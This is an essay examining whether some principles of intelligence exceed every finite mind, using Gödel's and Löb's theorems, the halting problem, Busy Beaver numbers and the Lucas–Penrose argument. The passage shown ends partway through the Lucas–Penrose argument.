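# Are there principles of intelligence that no finite mind could understand? The argument from self-reference and the formal results that test it

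## What the claim says and the logic it rests on

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems on what formal systems of mathematics cannot prove. Five years later Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that some precisely defined problems have no general method of solution. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since drawn on these results, which are not about intelligence, to ask whether intelligence rests on principles that some or all minds cannot understand.

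Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, addresses the question in a parenthetical remark in *Complex Novelty* (2008), an essay on whether someone with a very long life would run out of interesting things to learn. He writes that some insights are beyond any brain below a certain size and quality of design. He thinks humans are not at the top of this scale and doubts that it has a top. He attributes the opposite view, that humans can understand anything understandable, to the Australian novelist Greg Egan. A passage from Egan reproduced in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) supports this attribution. Egan grants that billion-year-old aliens might think faster and know more, but he believes that humans with patience and "a very large notebook" could understand whatever the aliens had to tell them.

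### Every mind, some principle

The two men disagree, but about less than it seems, and the order of two small words matters a good deal. Take a finite mind to be any reasoner with a finite description, such as a program or a brain. The weaker claim is that for every finite mind there is some principle of intelligence that it cannot grasp, though another finite mind may. The stronger claim is that there is some principle of intelligence that no finite mind at all can grasp. With G(m, p) for "mind m grasps principle p", they look like this:

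- weaker claim: ∀m ∃p ¬G(m, p)
- stronger claim: ∃p ∀m ¬G(m, p)

The stronger claim implies the weaker one, but the converse does not hold. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the rest.

Yudkowsky's remark that there is no maximum belongs with the weaker claim and adds to it, since a scale without a top means that some better mind understands whatever one mind misses. Egan's view is compatible with the stronger claim. If some principle were beyond every finite mind, it would not count as understandable, and humans could still understand everything that is. Yudkowsky and Egan disagree about whether a human with enough time and paper can understand whatever any other finite mind can.

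Anyone who accepts the weaker claim and rejects the stronger one must also accept that intelligence has infinitely many principles, assuming that combining minds preserves what each one grasps. Suppose there were only forty principles, each within the reach of some finite mind. The finite descriptions of those minds could be joined into one finite description, and the combined mind would grasp all forty principles, which contradicts the weaker claim. One could reject the assumption because a committee of experts need not include anyone who understands the whole, but the argument would then be about what "grasp" means.

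A claim about human minds covers only one kind of finite mind. In *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) claimed that the systems humans can break down into human-sized pieces are a tiny subset of all those with a regular structure to find. Even if that is right, it does not follow that any of the remaining systems embodies a principle of intelligence, or that a larger mind would also be unable to break them down. Gödel's notion of an "absolutely" undecidable mathematical problem was also limited to human minds. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind can surpass every finite machine or such problems exist. As the philosopher Panu Raatikainen notes in a review of the essay collection *Gödel's Disjunction* (2016), Gödel meant problems that no proof conceivable by the human mind would settle, which leaves open whether some other mind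 could conceive of a proof that does.

Not every hard mathematical fact is a principle of intelligence. On Yudkowsky's account, an insight makes later problems easier, and it is deep if it does so for many of them. Someone might not know that 845 times 109 is 92,105, but learning it would help them with almost nothing else. The statements that Gödel's proofs produce are closer to that fact than to a deep insight. Raatikainen, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, describes them as extremely complicated formulas without intuitive significance, made for the proof. Settling one of them may not make a reasoner any more intelligent.

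### Four senses of grasp

To grasp a principle may mean being able to state it, use it, check it, or prove it correct. Someone can have one of these abilities without another, even with a Rubik's Cube. As a boy, Yudkowsky worked on a cube on and off for months, then tried the move sequences from a library book and discovered that somebody had taken his cube apart and reassembled it in a position that no turns could solve. Some positions are unsolvable because of parity, since no series of turns can exchange exactly two pieces and leave all the others in place. A child who can repeat that rule can state the principle, but using it means recognizing that two pieces are exchanged and taking the cube apart instead of continuing to turn it.

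The proof takes a few lines. A quarter turn of one face moves four corner pieces in one cycle and four edge pieces in another. Moving four pieces in a cycle is equivalent to three exchanges of two pieces, so each quarter turn amounts to six exchanges, and any sequence of turns amounts to an even number. By a standard theorem, no rearrangement can result from both an odd and an even number of exchanges, so no sequence of turns can produce a single exchange. Many people who would never have found this proof can check it, meaning they can follow it and see that it holds.

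Yudkowsky relied on this kind of distinction as early as 1996. A correspondent had proposed that all undamaged humans and "other sentiences" share the same area of comprehensibility. The correspondent thought minds might differ as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, but that no mind exceeds ours the way a computer exceeds a wristwatch. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, replied with the case of a person who has lost the visual cortex and so cannot picture a two-dimensional scene. He wrote that such a person could comprehend an Escher painting only intellectually, as a puzzle about which constraints fit together. He suspected that humans with unlimited memory might need billions of lifetimes to comprehend, even in that way, something a superior mind had invented offhand. The person in his example can state and check facts about the picture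 but cannot use it as a sighted person does. Both sides can accept these facts, and whether they amount to understanding the picture is a question about what the word "understanding" means.

Someone may also be able to state a solution without being able to check that it works. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives the example of an air conditioner. People of the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand why running river water over nearby surfaces would help. If they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they could copy it line for line but would not recognise it as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. In the example, however, nobody explains the machine or switches it on. A little physics would supply the missing knowledge, and neither the weaker claim nor the stronger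 one is about limits that teaching can remove.

The stronger claim is false of every principle that has a finite formulation, if understanding a principle means being able to state it or use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when a given formal system cannot prove a statement A, another system trivially can, by taking A as an axiom. A reasoner that works with the new system has a finite description, can state A, and can prove it in one line. If the principle is a method rather than a statement, a finite reasoner can include the method in its own program and apply it.

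The obvious reply is that adopting an axiom is not the same as understanding it. If the old system can neither prove nor disprove A, a reasoner could adopt the negation of A just as easily, and a reasoner that would accept either has shown no insight. This is a good reply, but it has to require that the reasoner have good grounds for accepting its axioms. Requiring a proof of A from *other* axioms is not enough, because the reasoner can adopt those just as freely. With the axioms B and "if B, then A", for example, it can prove A in two steps. The definition of a formal system does not specify which axioms a reasoner has good grounds to accept.

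The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in his chapter *Absolute Provability and Safe Knowledge of Axioms* in the 2016 collection, uses a notion of provability that does not depend on any one formal system. A hypothesis is absolutely decidable if it or its negation is provable in that sense, and since nobody can know a falsehood, only truths are absolutely provable. In *Gödel’s Disjunction* (2018), a review for Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, Francis McGonigal highlights Williamson's suggestion that other creatures might find different axioms obvious because their brains had evolved that way. According to Raatikainen, Williamson sees no principled place to stop this reasoning and concludes that any mathematical truth is provable in principle.

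If he is right, the stronger claim fails for mathematical principles even when grasping a principle means proving it. A defender can reply that a creature may be unable to doubt an axiom without understanding it. Other contributors to the volume think the underlying notion is too vague to support either conclusion. Stewart Shapiro, for example, doubts that there is a sharp and stable idea of what an idealised human could know. So the stronger claim cannot be assessed until its defender defines "grasp", and the definition has to be demanding.

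### Theories, programs and the diagonal argument

A theory here is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can list all the provable statements. The program runs through every finite string of symbols, keeps the strings that are correct proofs, and prints the last line of each, which is the statement proved. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication, and induction. Induction says that if something is true of zero, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a number, then it is true of all numbers.

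Listing the provable statements is a weaker ability than deciding whether a given statement is provable. A statement that appears on the list is provable, but its absence after a million years doesn't show that it is unprovable, because it may still appear later.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stricter. For example, a theory whose only axiom about numbers is 1 + 1 = 3 is consistent, because it has no other axiom that contradicts this one, but it is not sound, because the axiom is false.

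The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks these numbers in order and stops at the first counterexample will run forever exactly if the conjecture is true. A general test for halting would therefore settle the conjecture and many other problems.

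No program performs this task. If some program H did, a programmer could use it to build a second program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to determine whether p stops when given its own text, then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D either way. This is a diagonal argument, which refutes a procedure by constructing a case that does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

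The result shows that no one program can give the right answer in every case. For any single program and input, the right answer still exists, and a trivial program prints it, either the one that always prints "stops" or the one that always prints "runs forever". A programmer can also patch H with the correct answer about D, but the patched version then has a new D of its own.

D had to receive its own text from outside, but Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own full text and use it. More exactly, for every computable operation on a program text and an input, there is a program that applies the operation to its own text and whatever input it gets. An English instruction can use the same trick: *print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who obeys it writes out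 the whole instruction again. This avoids an infinite regress because the words occur once as a command and once as the text the command works on. A program can also count its own characters or pass its own text to a halting test. But having its own text does not let a program answer every question about what it will do, and the halting theorem also holds for programs that read themselves.

### Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem

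By Gödel's first theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, every consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose theorems a program can list, leaves some statement in its own language neither proved nor disproved. The halting problem shows why, at least for sound theories. If a sound theory settled every statement of the form "program p stops on input x", a program could decide halting by listing the theorems until either the statement or its negation turned up. No program can decide halting in every case, so every sound theory that can express such statements leaves some of them open.

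Gödel's own route yields a particular statement. He gave each formula and each proof a code number, so that facts about provability became facts about numbers. For a theory F he then constructed a sentence G for which F proves

G ↔ "F does not prove G".

If F proved G, F could also confirm by calculation that this proof exists. It would then prove "F proves G" and, by the equivalence, not-G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, which makes G true under the usual way of expressing provability. Showing that F does not prove not-G requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, but Rosser removed the need for it by using a different sentence in place of G.

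Gödel's theorem shows only that G is unprovable in F. Adding G to the axioms gives a theory that proves G but has a new unprovable sentence of its own, and this can be repeated without end. Every theory the theorem covers therefore has some statement it cannot prove, but no statement is unprovable in every theory, because any statement can be added as an axiom. Goodstein's theorem, which states that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero, is an example from ordinary mathematics of a statement that one theory cannot prove and a stronger one can. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Gödel's theorem also does not apply to some theories of interest. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication proves or disproves every statement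 in its language, and so does Alfred Tarski's version of Euclidean geometry.

Gödel's second theorem states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. F can itself carry out the first half of the argument above, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, which it does not. Peano arithmetic, for example, does not prove its own consistency, but Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using one further principle, a form of induction that continues past the whole numbers into an infinite ordering. The second theorem therefore allows convincing proofs of consistency from outside a theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that these are possible for many theories. Gentzen's principle is a general way of reasoning, unlike Gödel's artificial sentences, so it is about as close to a "principle"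 as the known unprovable statements come.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it. The result also depends on how the consistency statement is worded. Rosser devised an unusual definition of "provable" that picks out the same statements as the ordinary one as long as F is consistent, and F does prove its own "consistency" under that definition.

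Consistency is the least one wants from a theory. Soundness, which means that everything the theory proves is true, is harder to express. Tarski proved that no formula of F picks out the true statements of F's own language, so F cannot express its soundness in a single sentence. The closest substitute is a list of sentences of the form "if F proves A, then A", one for each statement A. These are reflection principles, statements by which a reasoner affirms that what some theory proves, or what some reasoner believes, can be trusted.

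Martin Löb showed in 1955 that F can prove the reflection principle "if F proves A, then A" only when it already proves A, a result now called Löb's theorem. F can prove the principle for 2 + 2 = 4, but this adds nothing because F proves the sum anyway. Unless F proves Goldbach's conjecture, it cannot prove even that the conjecture would be true if F proved it.

Löb's theorem can be proved from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose that F proves the conditional for A but does not prove A. Then F together with not-A is consistent. From the conditional and not-A, this theory proves that F does not prove A. But that is the same as saying that F together with not-A is consistent, so the theory has proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Conversely, Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is a contradiction. Löb's theorem restricts which of its own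 reflection principles a theory can prove. A stronger theory can prove all of F's reflection principles, and this difference matters for an agent that must approve a successor by proof.

### Shortest programs and guesses that settle

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Switching from one programming language to another changes any object's complexity by no more than the same fixed amount.

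No program computes this quantity for all strings. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That string would then have a program far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts its complexity. The length of any program that prints a string is still an upper bound on the string's complexity.

A question with no computable answer can still be learnable in the limit, which means that a guesser can reach the right answer after changing its guess finitely many times, though it may never be able to confirm that the answer is right. The simplest case is whether a program halts. The guesser starts with "runs forever", runs the program, and switches to "stops" if the program stops. It changes its guess at most once and ends up right about every program, but it can never confirm that a program runs forever. Kolmogorov complexity,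 the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, can be learned the same way. The guesser runs all programs side by side and keeps the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far, which stops falling after some finite time. Yudkowsky's argument from the Busy Beaver numbers, the longest running times of halting machines of each size, depends on learning of this kind.

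Even this sort of guesser can't answer some questions, such as whether a program stops on *every* input. Each input on which the program stops is weak evidence for yes, and an input on which it seems stuck is weak evidence for no, but no rule for revising the guess settles on the right answer for all programs.

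## The view that there is always more for a mind to understand

Yudkowsky's remark about insights beyond the reach of smaller brains is part of a longer argument in *Complex Novelty*. The essay begins with Peer, a character in Egan's novel *Permutation City* who can rewrite his own tastes. Peer has written over three hundred comic operas, proved new results in group theory and studied the human brain for sixty-seven years. He now carves table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying and asks whether a mind that lives long enough must run out of better things to do.

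### Insights that need earlier insights

Someone solving their first Rubik's Cube discovers general ideas such as parity and the "operator", a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves almost everything else alone. They learn much less from a second cube, and probably nothing as basic even from a four-dimensional one. Learning therefore uses up what there is to learn, and a smarter mind uses it up sooner because it generalises faster. On this reasoning, Peer would do best to make himself less intelligent, so that making table legs becomes difficult again.

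Yudkowsky answers that learning also opens up new problems. Group theory is easier to invent after solving a Rubik's Cube, and some insights are impossible without earlier ones. He sees growth in intelligence as the same process at a higher level. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that a human would find very boring, but he would bet against anyone training one to solve a cube, let alone understand parity. Humans tire of a given problem sooner but have more problems to enjoy.

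Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, had made a bolder claim, that the space of enjoyable problems grows exponentially with a linear increase in intelligence. The step from ape to human suggested this to him, though he admitted that he lacked the mathematics to demonstrate it. By 2008 his argument relied on a weaker claim. The number of problems a mind can represent doubles with every extra bit of description, but he allowed that the number worth its time may grow only as the square of the description's length. Even that would give a mind more problems than it could bear to finish before moving up a level.

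If Yudkowsky would win his bet, the chimpanzee comparison shows that one kind of finite mind misses something another kind grasps. But it covers only one step on the scale, and humans may have crossed the last such threshold, as Egan believes. More problems also need not mean more deep insights, since a bigger cube is a new problem but may not require a new insight. Yudkowsky himself considers the possibility that a mind might collect every insight as deep as parity, then the shallower ones, until only the products of three-digit numbers were left. He replies that any list of the deep insights known so far is bounded, and that nobody is entitled to declare it complete. This doesn't show that the list is incomplete, so he turns to Gödel. He calls Gödelian arguments dangerous tools in a debate, and thinks they favour an inexhaustible supply of deep insights "but inconclusively and only by loose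 analogies".

### The Busy Beaver numbers

His example is a function that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and is in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads the current cell, and a table determines whether it halts or, if not, which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. There are finitely many such tables for a given number of states n. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when started on a tape of zeros, excluding machines that never halt.

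With one state the answer is 1. The machine either halts at once or moves to a fresh zero in the same state, and then it repeats that move forever. With two states the answer is 6, and the following machine achieves it:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

Starting in state A, the machine writes four 1s in its first five steps. On the sixth it reads a 1 in state B and halts.

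No program computes S(n) for every n. If one did, it would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because an n-state machine that is still running after S(n) steps will never stop. A computable upper bound on S(n) would also solve it, so no computable function stays above S(n) for every n. Yudkowsky takes this growth to suggest that each new Turing machine behaves in a new and interesting way. He describes the numbers as something like an infinite sequence of deep insights, all of them learnable, which cannot be reduced to their predecessors or to any "learnable abstract summary". He must mean a summary that yields the values, since the definition of S(n) is itself a one-sentence summary.

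### The fifth number and the sixth

When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians had proved that the first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and they believed but had not proved that the fifth was 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after that many steps. Nobody had found one that took longer to halt, but many machines were still running and might have halted later.

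Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe how an online collaboration settled the matter. Tristan Stérin founded it in 2022, and most of its contributors had no academic post. In spring 2024 a contributor under the name mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables. Leaving out those that differ only in the names of states or in entries the machine never reaches reduces them to 181,385,789 machines, and the proof settles every one. This is roughly how:

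| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Short run that ends in a halt or a detectable loop | 175,373,810 |
| Two general searches for a set the machine cannot leave | 6,011,719 |
| A ready-made set for each machine, which Coq only checks | 40 |
| Long run until the machine halts | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proof | 13 |

The main idea is to find a set of configurations that the machine cannot leave. A configuration is everything about a machine at one moment: its state, its position on the tape and the contents of the tape. If the set contains the starting configuration and no halting one, and every step from a configuration in the set leads to another in the set, then the machine never halts. The methods differ in the kinds of set they look for.

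General methods therefore settled all but a few dozen of the machines, and thirteen needed individual arguments. One of these, Skelet #1, starts looping only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly report on this research, contributors finished translating the whole proof into Lean, a second proof checker, in July 2026.

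The sixth number is still unknown. In 2008 the best lower bound had 2,880 digits. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that one contributor broke the record in June 2025 and again nine days later. S(6) is now known to exceed a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. By 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, out of about 33 billion.

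Some of the undecided machines encode hard problems about whole numbers. Antihydra, isolated in June 2024, starts with 8 and applies a simple rule over and over. It multiplies an even number by 3/2, and it multiplies an odd number by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra halts exactly if the odd numbers at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. By a probabilistic estimate, the chance of that is below one in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has proved that it never halts, and the rule resembles the one in the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). The prediction is partly a joke, because similar ones have failed. Radó called the four-state case hopeless in 1963, and Allen Brady, who had solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would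 ever prove the five-state value.

### Right in the end without knowing it

Although no program computes the Busy Beaver numbers, each of them is learnable in the limit. For a given n, a guesser runs all the n-state machines side by side and always guesses the longest run among those that have halted so far. The guess rises only when another machine halts, so it changes finitely many times, because there are finitely many machines. Once every machine has halted or run for S(n) steps, the guess is right and stays right. But the guesser cannot tell whether a machine that is still running will eventually halt and raise the guess.

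The history of the fifth number followed this pattern. The record stood at 134,467 steps after a competition in Dortmund in 1983 and reached 47,176,870 in 1989. Anyone who then guessed that the record was the true value was right, but this was not known for certain until thirty-five years later.

The guesser poses a problem for the weaker claim because it is one short program that works for every n. If grasping a Busy Beaver number meant reaching the right value and keeping it, a single finite mind with unlimited time and memory would grasp them all. A human with enough paper could carry out the same procedure, with the kind of patience Egan relies on. Busy Beaver numbers support the weaker claim only if "grasp" means something more demanding, such as proving the value.

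### What a single theory can settle

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that every sound theory has a limit on how complex it can prove a string to be. The proof adapts the argument that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity. A program can list the theorems of a theory F until it finds one of the form "the complexity of string x is above a billion bits", and then print x. For the theories that mathematicians use, this program is far shorter than a billion bits, so the complexity of x is below a billion bits and the theorem is false. A sound F therefore proves no theorem of this form, although all but finitely many strings are that complex. It can settle the exact complexity of only finitely many strings.

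The same idea applies to the Busy Beaver numbers. For a given n, a machine can list F's theorems until it finds one of the form "S(n) = b", then run for another b steps and halt. Listing the theorems takes a fixed number of states, and writing n in digits takes far fewer than n states when n is large, so the whole machine fits into n states for every large enough n. If F proved the value of S(n) for such an n, this n-state machine would halt after more than S(n) steps, which is impossible by the definition of S(n). Every sound theory can therefore prove the values of only finitely many Busy Beaver numbers.

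For Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics, BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* puts the start of this failure somewhere from 6 to 215 states. The lower figure is 6 because ZF can prove the fifth value. The upper figure comes from a machine that Vladimir Reshetnikov presented on 21 October 2026, with a formally checked proof. The machine lists the theorems of ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove this. It therefore cannot prove the value of S(215) either. If ZF could prove that S(215) = b, it could also prove, by calculation, that the machine is still running after b steps. It would follow that the machine never halts, so ZF would have proved its own consistency.

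*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) introduced the first explicit machine of this type, which had 7,910 states, and asked whether the true threshold was nearer ten or a million. By August 2025 the record was 432, and in October 2026 it fell four times, partly with the help of AI systems. These figures reflect how small a machine people have managed to design for a proof search, so the threshold itself may be much lower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZF already fails at 20 states, and in a comment under *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, his post on the 2025 bound, he wrote that he ought to lower his estimate. Each theory has its own threshold. The 192-state machine that theHigherGeometer (2026) reported in a Mathstodon post concerns New Foundations, a different set theory, so it does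 not lower the figure for ZF. Stronger theories have thresholds too, and there is a 493-state machine for ZF extended with very large infinite sets.

Yet for every n, some sound theory proves the value of S(n). Let b be the true value of S(215) and add "S(215) = b" to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The new theory is sound and proves the value in one line. It also proves the consistency of ZF, as Aaronson notes, crediting Oscar Cunningham. The proof is the calculation just described, using the value of b given by the new axiom. Adding more axioms of this kind can produce a sequence of ever stronger theories, each with a higher threshold.

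One objection is that nobody knows which number to put in the axiom, but a long enough calculation would refute any wrong number. If the number is too small, some 215-state machine halts later than the axiom allows, and running that machine shows this. If it is too large, running all the machines for that many steps shows that none halts at the stated step. Peano arithmetic therefore refutes every false equation of the form "S(215) = b", and only the true one never leads to a contradiction. There is no such test for an arbitrary undecided statement. But a reasoner that has adopted the true value is, like the guesser, right without being able to confirm it by any finite amount of calculation of this kind.

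The same result holds for minds. Any finite mind that never asserts a false value of S(n) asserts only finitely many of the values, because the argument above still works when a simulation of the mind replaces the list of theorems. For every such mind, there is a mathematical fact that it never establishes and that another such mind does. This is the weaker claim, applied to mathematics. The result covers minds that make mistakes, as human mathematicians do, only insofar as their mistakes can be set aside.

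It does not follow that some principle is beyond every finite mind, because for each value, some finite mind can prove it. The whole sequence is also a poor candidate for such a principle, even though no mind computes all of it. Any mind that can follow the definition can state what the sequence is and understand the proof that no method computes it. Since no such method exists, minds are not failing to understand one.

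### New insight or only more computation

In this form, even the weaker claim is about facts. Yudkowsky speaks of deep insights, so he needs infinitely many of the new machines to each require a new idea.

Part of this view can be proved. No finite collection of correct programs can determine for every machine whether it halts, because combining them would solve the halting problem. However many methods mathematicians have, they will eventually need another. But the theorem doesn't restrict what counts as a method. A program that only adds the correct answer for one more machine counts as much as the idea of a set that a machine cannot leave. The theorem would hold even if every new method only added one more answer in this way.

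Irreducible facts can also have no pattern. Chaitin's halting probability is the chance that a program written by tossing a coin for each bit will stop. A guesser can learn each of its binary digits in the limit, but a sound theory can prove the values of only finitely many of them. No program can predict the later digits from the earlier ones. The digits meet Yudkowsky's conditions of being learnable and irreducible, yet they pass every computable statistical test for randomness. The fact that no summary can replace a sequence is therefore weak evidence that its terms are deep.

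The guesser further weakens Yudkowsky's argument. The numbers are supposed to be a source of insight because they are learnable, but the program that learns them does the same thing for every n. It runs the machines and records which have halted. It needs no new ideas whether the machines have 6 states or 600, and its work is more like Peer's than a mathematician's. Only someone who wants to know the answer after a finite time needs new ideas.

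For people who do want that, the record so far is mixed, because exceptional machines keep appearing but remain extremely rare. At four states, three general methods settle all 858,909 machines. At five states, the same methods settle nearly everything, but forty machines need ready-made sets and thirteen need individual proofs. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that 17 of the forty cannot be settled by any method of the simpler kind that suffices for four states. For six states, contributors had written about 2,000 individual proofs by the time of the paper, with 1,214 machines still undecided. That is about one individual proof for every 16 million machines, compared with one for every 14 million at five states.

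An individual proof does not always contain a new idea either. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September reports that the list of undecided six-state machines shrank from 964 to 797 between 8 and 30 September, with increasing use of AI solvers. The solved machines included a class of 16 and a group of 31 with similar behaviour, so one idea can evidently be enough to solve many machines.

More computation alone has achieved less than new methods. Rerunning an existing program with much larger limits settled 11 of 2,728 undecided machines, according to BusyBeaverWiki, whereas a new version of one of the set-finding methods settled 113 of 1,534 when first applied. The two lists date from different stages, so the comparison is rough. For Space Needle, another machine whose behavior depends on a hard number problem, a calculation of 100 million terms turned up no power of 2, which left open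 whether any other term is one.

Understanding how a machine behaves may also not be enough to determine whether it halts. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge had built a system that found and formally proved compact rules for 11 six-state machines. The rules describe many steps at once, much as the rule about odd and even numbers does for Antihydra. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 halts. Counting Busy Beaver values is therefore a poor way to count insights, since these rules provide insight without giving the value, and the guesser has the value without any insight.

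### Facts about machines and principles of intelligence

Two commenters on *Complex Novelty* objected that the numbers did not matter. One of them did not see how solving the n-th irrelevant mathematical problem was better than turning the n-th table leg, and the other asked what utility solving the Busy Beaver problem for 254 states had.

A single value of the busy beaver function would settle many problems. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Anyone who knew S(25), the most steps a 25-state machine can take before halting, could run the machine for that many steps and see whether it had stopped. Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, thinks that the first hundred values probably encode a huge portion of all interesting mathematical truth. Knowing these values would make so many later problems easier that they look very deep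 by Yudkowsky's standard.

But these values make those problems easier only for a reasoner that can run a machine for S(25) steps, and S(6) is already far beyond any physical computer. Aaronson adds the condition that people be able to use the values if they knew them. A mathematician who was given the value of S(25) would be no better at proving theorems about primes. In the senses of "grasp" that matter for intelligence, the mathematician could perhaps state the value but not use it.

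The methods behind the proofs are better candidates for principles of intelligence. One method is to find a set of configurations that a process cannot leave. It can be used to reason about any program, and software engineers use it to show that their code cannot reach a dangerous state, so someone who learns it can solve problems unrelated to Busy Beavers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that proving Busy Beaver values would be an ambitious benchmark for machine intelligence. Their suggestion is plausible because success would depend on methods like this one. Success on a benchmark is evidence of intelligence, but the individual answers need not be principles of it, just as the answers to a logic exam need not be principles of logic.

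A defender of Yudkowsky's view would therefore have to show that methods of this useful kind never run out. The halting theorem guarantees an endless supply of methods only if single-answer patches count, and nobody has shown that the supply is endless without them. A theorem about a task that intelligent agents clearly have to perform would be more relevant. Shane Legg's theorem is about such a task, prediction, and it bears on whether strong intelligence can have a short theory.

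## The view that no mind can fully understand itself

A finite mind may be unable to fully understand itself. If every mind had this limit, and each missed something different, the weaker claim would be true, and the missing truths would be about reasoning rather than the running times of small machines. The argument for this view starts with Gödel's 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society.

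### Gödel's disjunction

The lecture's conclusion, now called Gödel's disjunction, is that even within pure mathematics, the human mind either "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or can never solve certain diophantine problems, or both. Diophantine problems are questions about whether certain polynomial equations have whole-number solutions.

Charlesworth (2019) reconstructs the reasoning in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*. Suppose that everything the mind can prove in arithmetic is true. If a machine can list all these statements, they are the theorems of a consistent theory. By Gödel's second theorem, that theory does not prove its own consistency, so the mind cannot prove this consistency statement, which Gödel had shown is equivalent to a diophantine problem. If no machine can list the statements, the mind surpasses every machine.

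In 1986 the logician William Reinhardt found a shorter argument for a similar result. By Tarski's theorem, no program lists exactly the true statements of arithmetic. Any collection of true statements therefore either leaves out some truth of arithmetic or includes a set that no program can list. This holds for the contents of a textbook as well as for the output of a mind, so it shows little about minds. Gödel's version is more informative because it identifies a missing truth. Given a description of the machine, a program can write down the statement that the machine is consistent.

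Gödel also concluded that if the mind is a machine, it can never know with mathematical certainty that all the rules it follows are correct, because that knowledge would give it a proof that they are consistent. It may still recognise each rule individually as correct.

The argument assumes a mind that makes no mistakes. A single contradiction in what the mind proves would defeat the argument, because Gödel's theorem covers only consistent theories. Charlesworth objects that real people do make mistakes, even in mathematics. In 1879 and 1880 two mathematicians published proofs that four colours are enough to colour any flat map, and each error went unnoticed for more than a decade. Gödel knew that people are fallible, according to his interpreter Hao Wang. His disjunction is about an idealised mind with its errors already removed.

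### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose in books of 1989 and 1994, tried to establish the first half of the disjunction. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine T proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. Everything she can prove is true, and she knows this.
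3. She therefore knows that everything T proves is true, and so that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, if T is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and G is true.
5. She can follow this reasoning, so she can prove G.
6. She can therefore prove something that T cannot, which contradicts the first premise. No such machine exists.

The third step does not follow from the first two. The first premise is that T matches her, but the third step requires her to *know* that it does. Without that knowledge, she can prove only that G is true if T is consistent, and T proves this as well.

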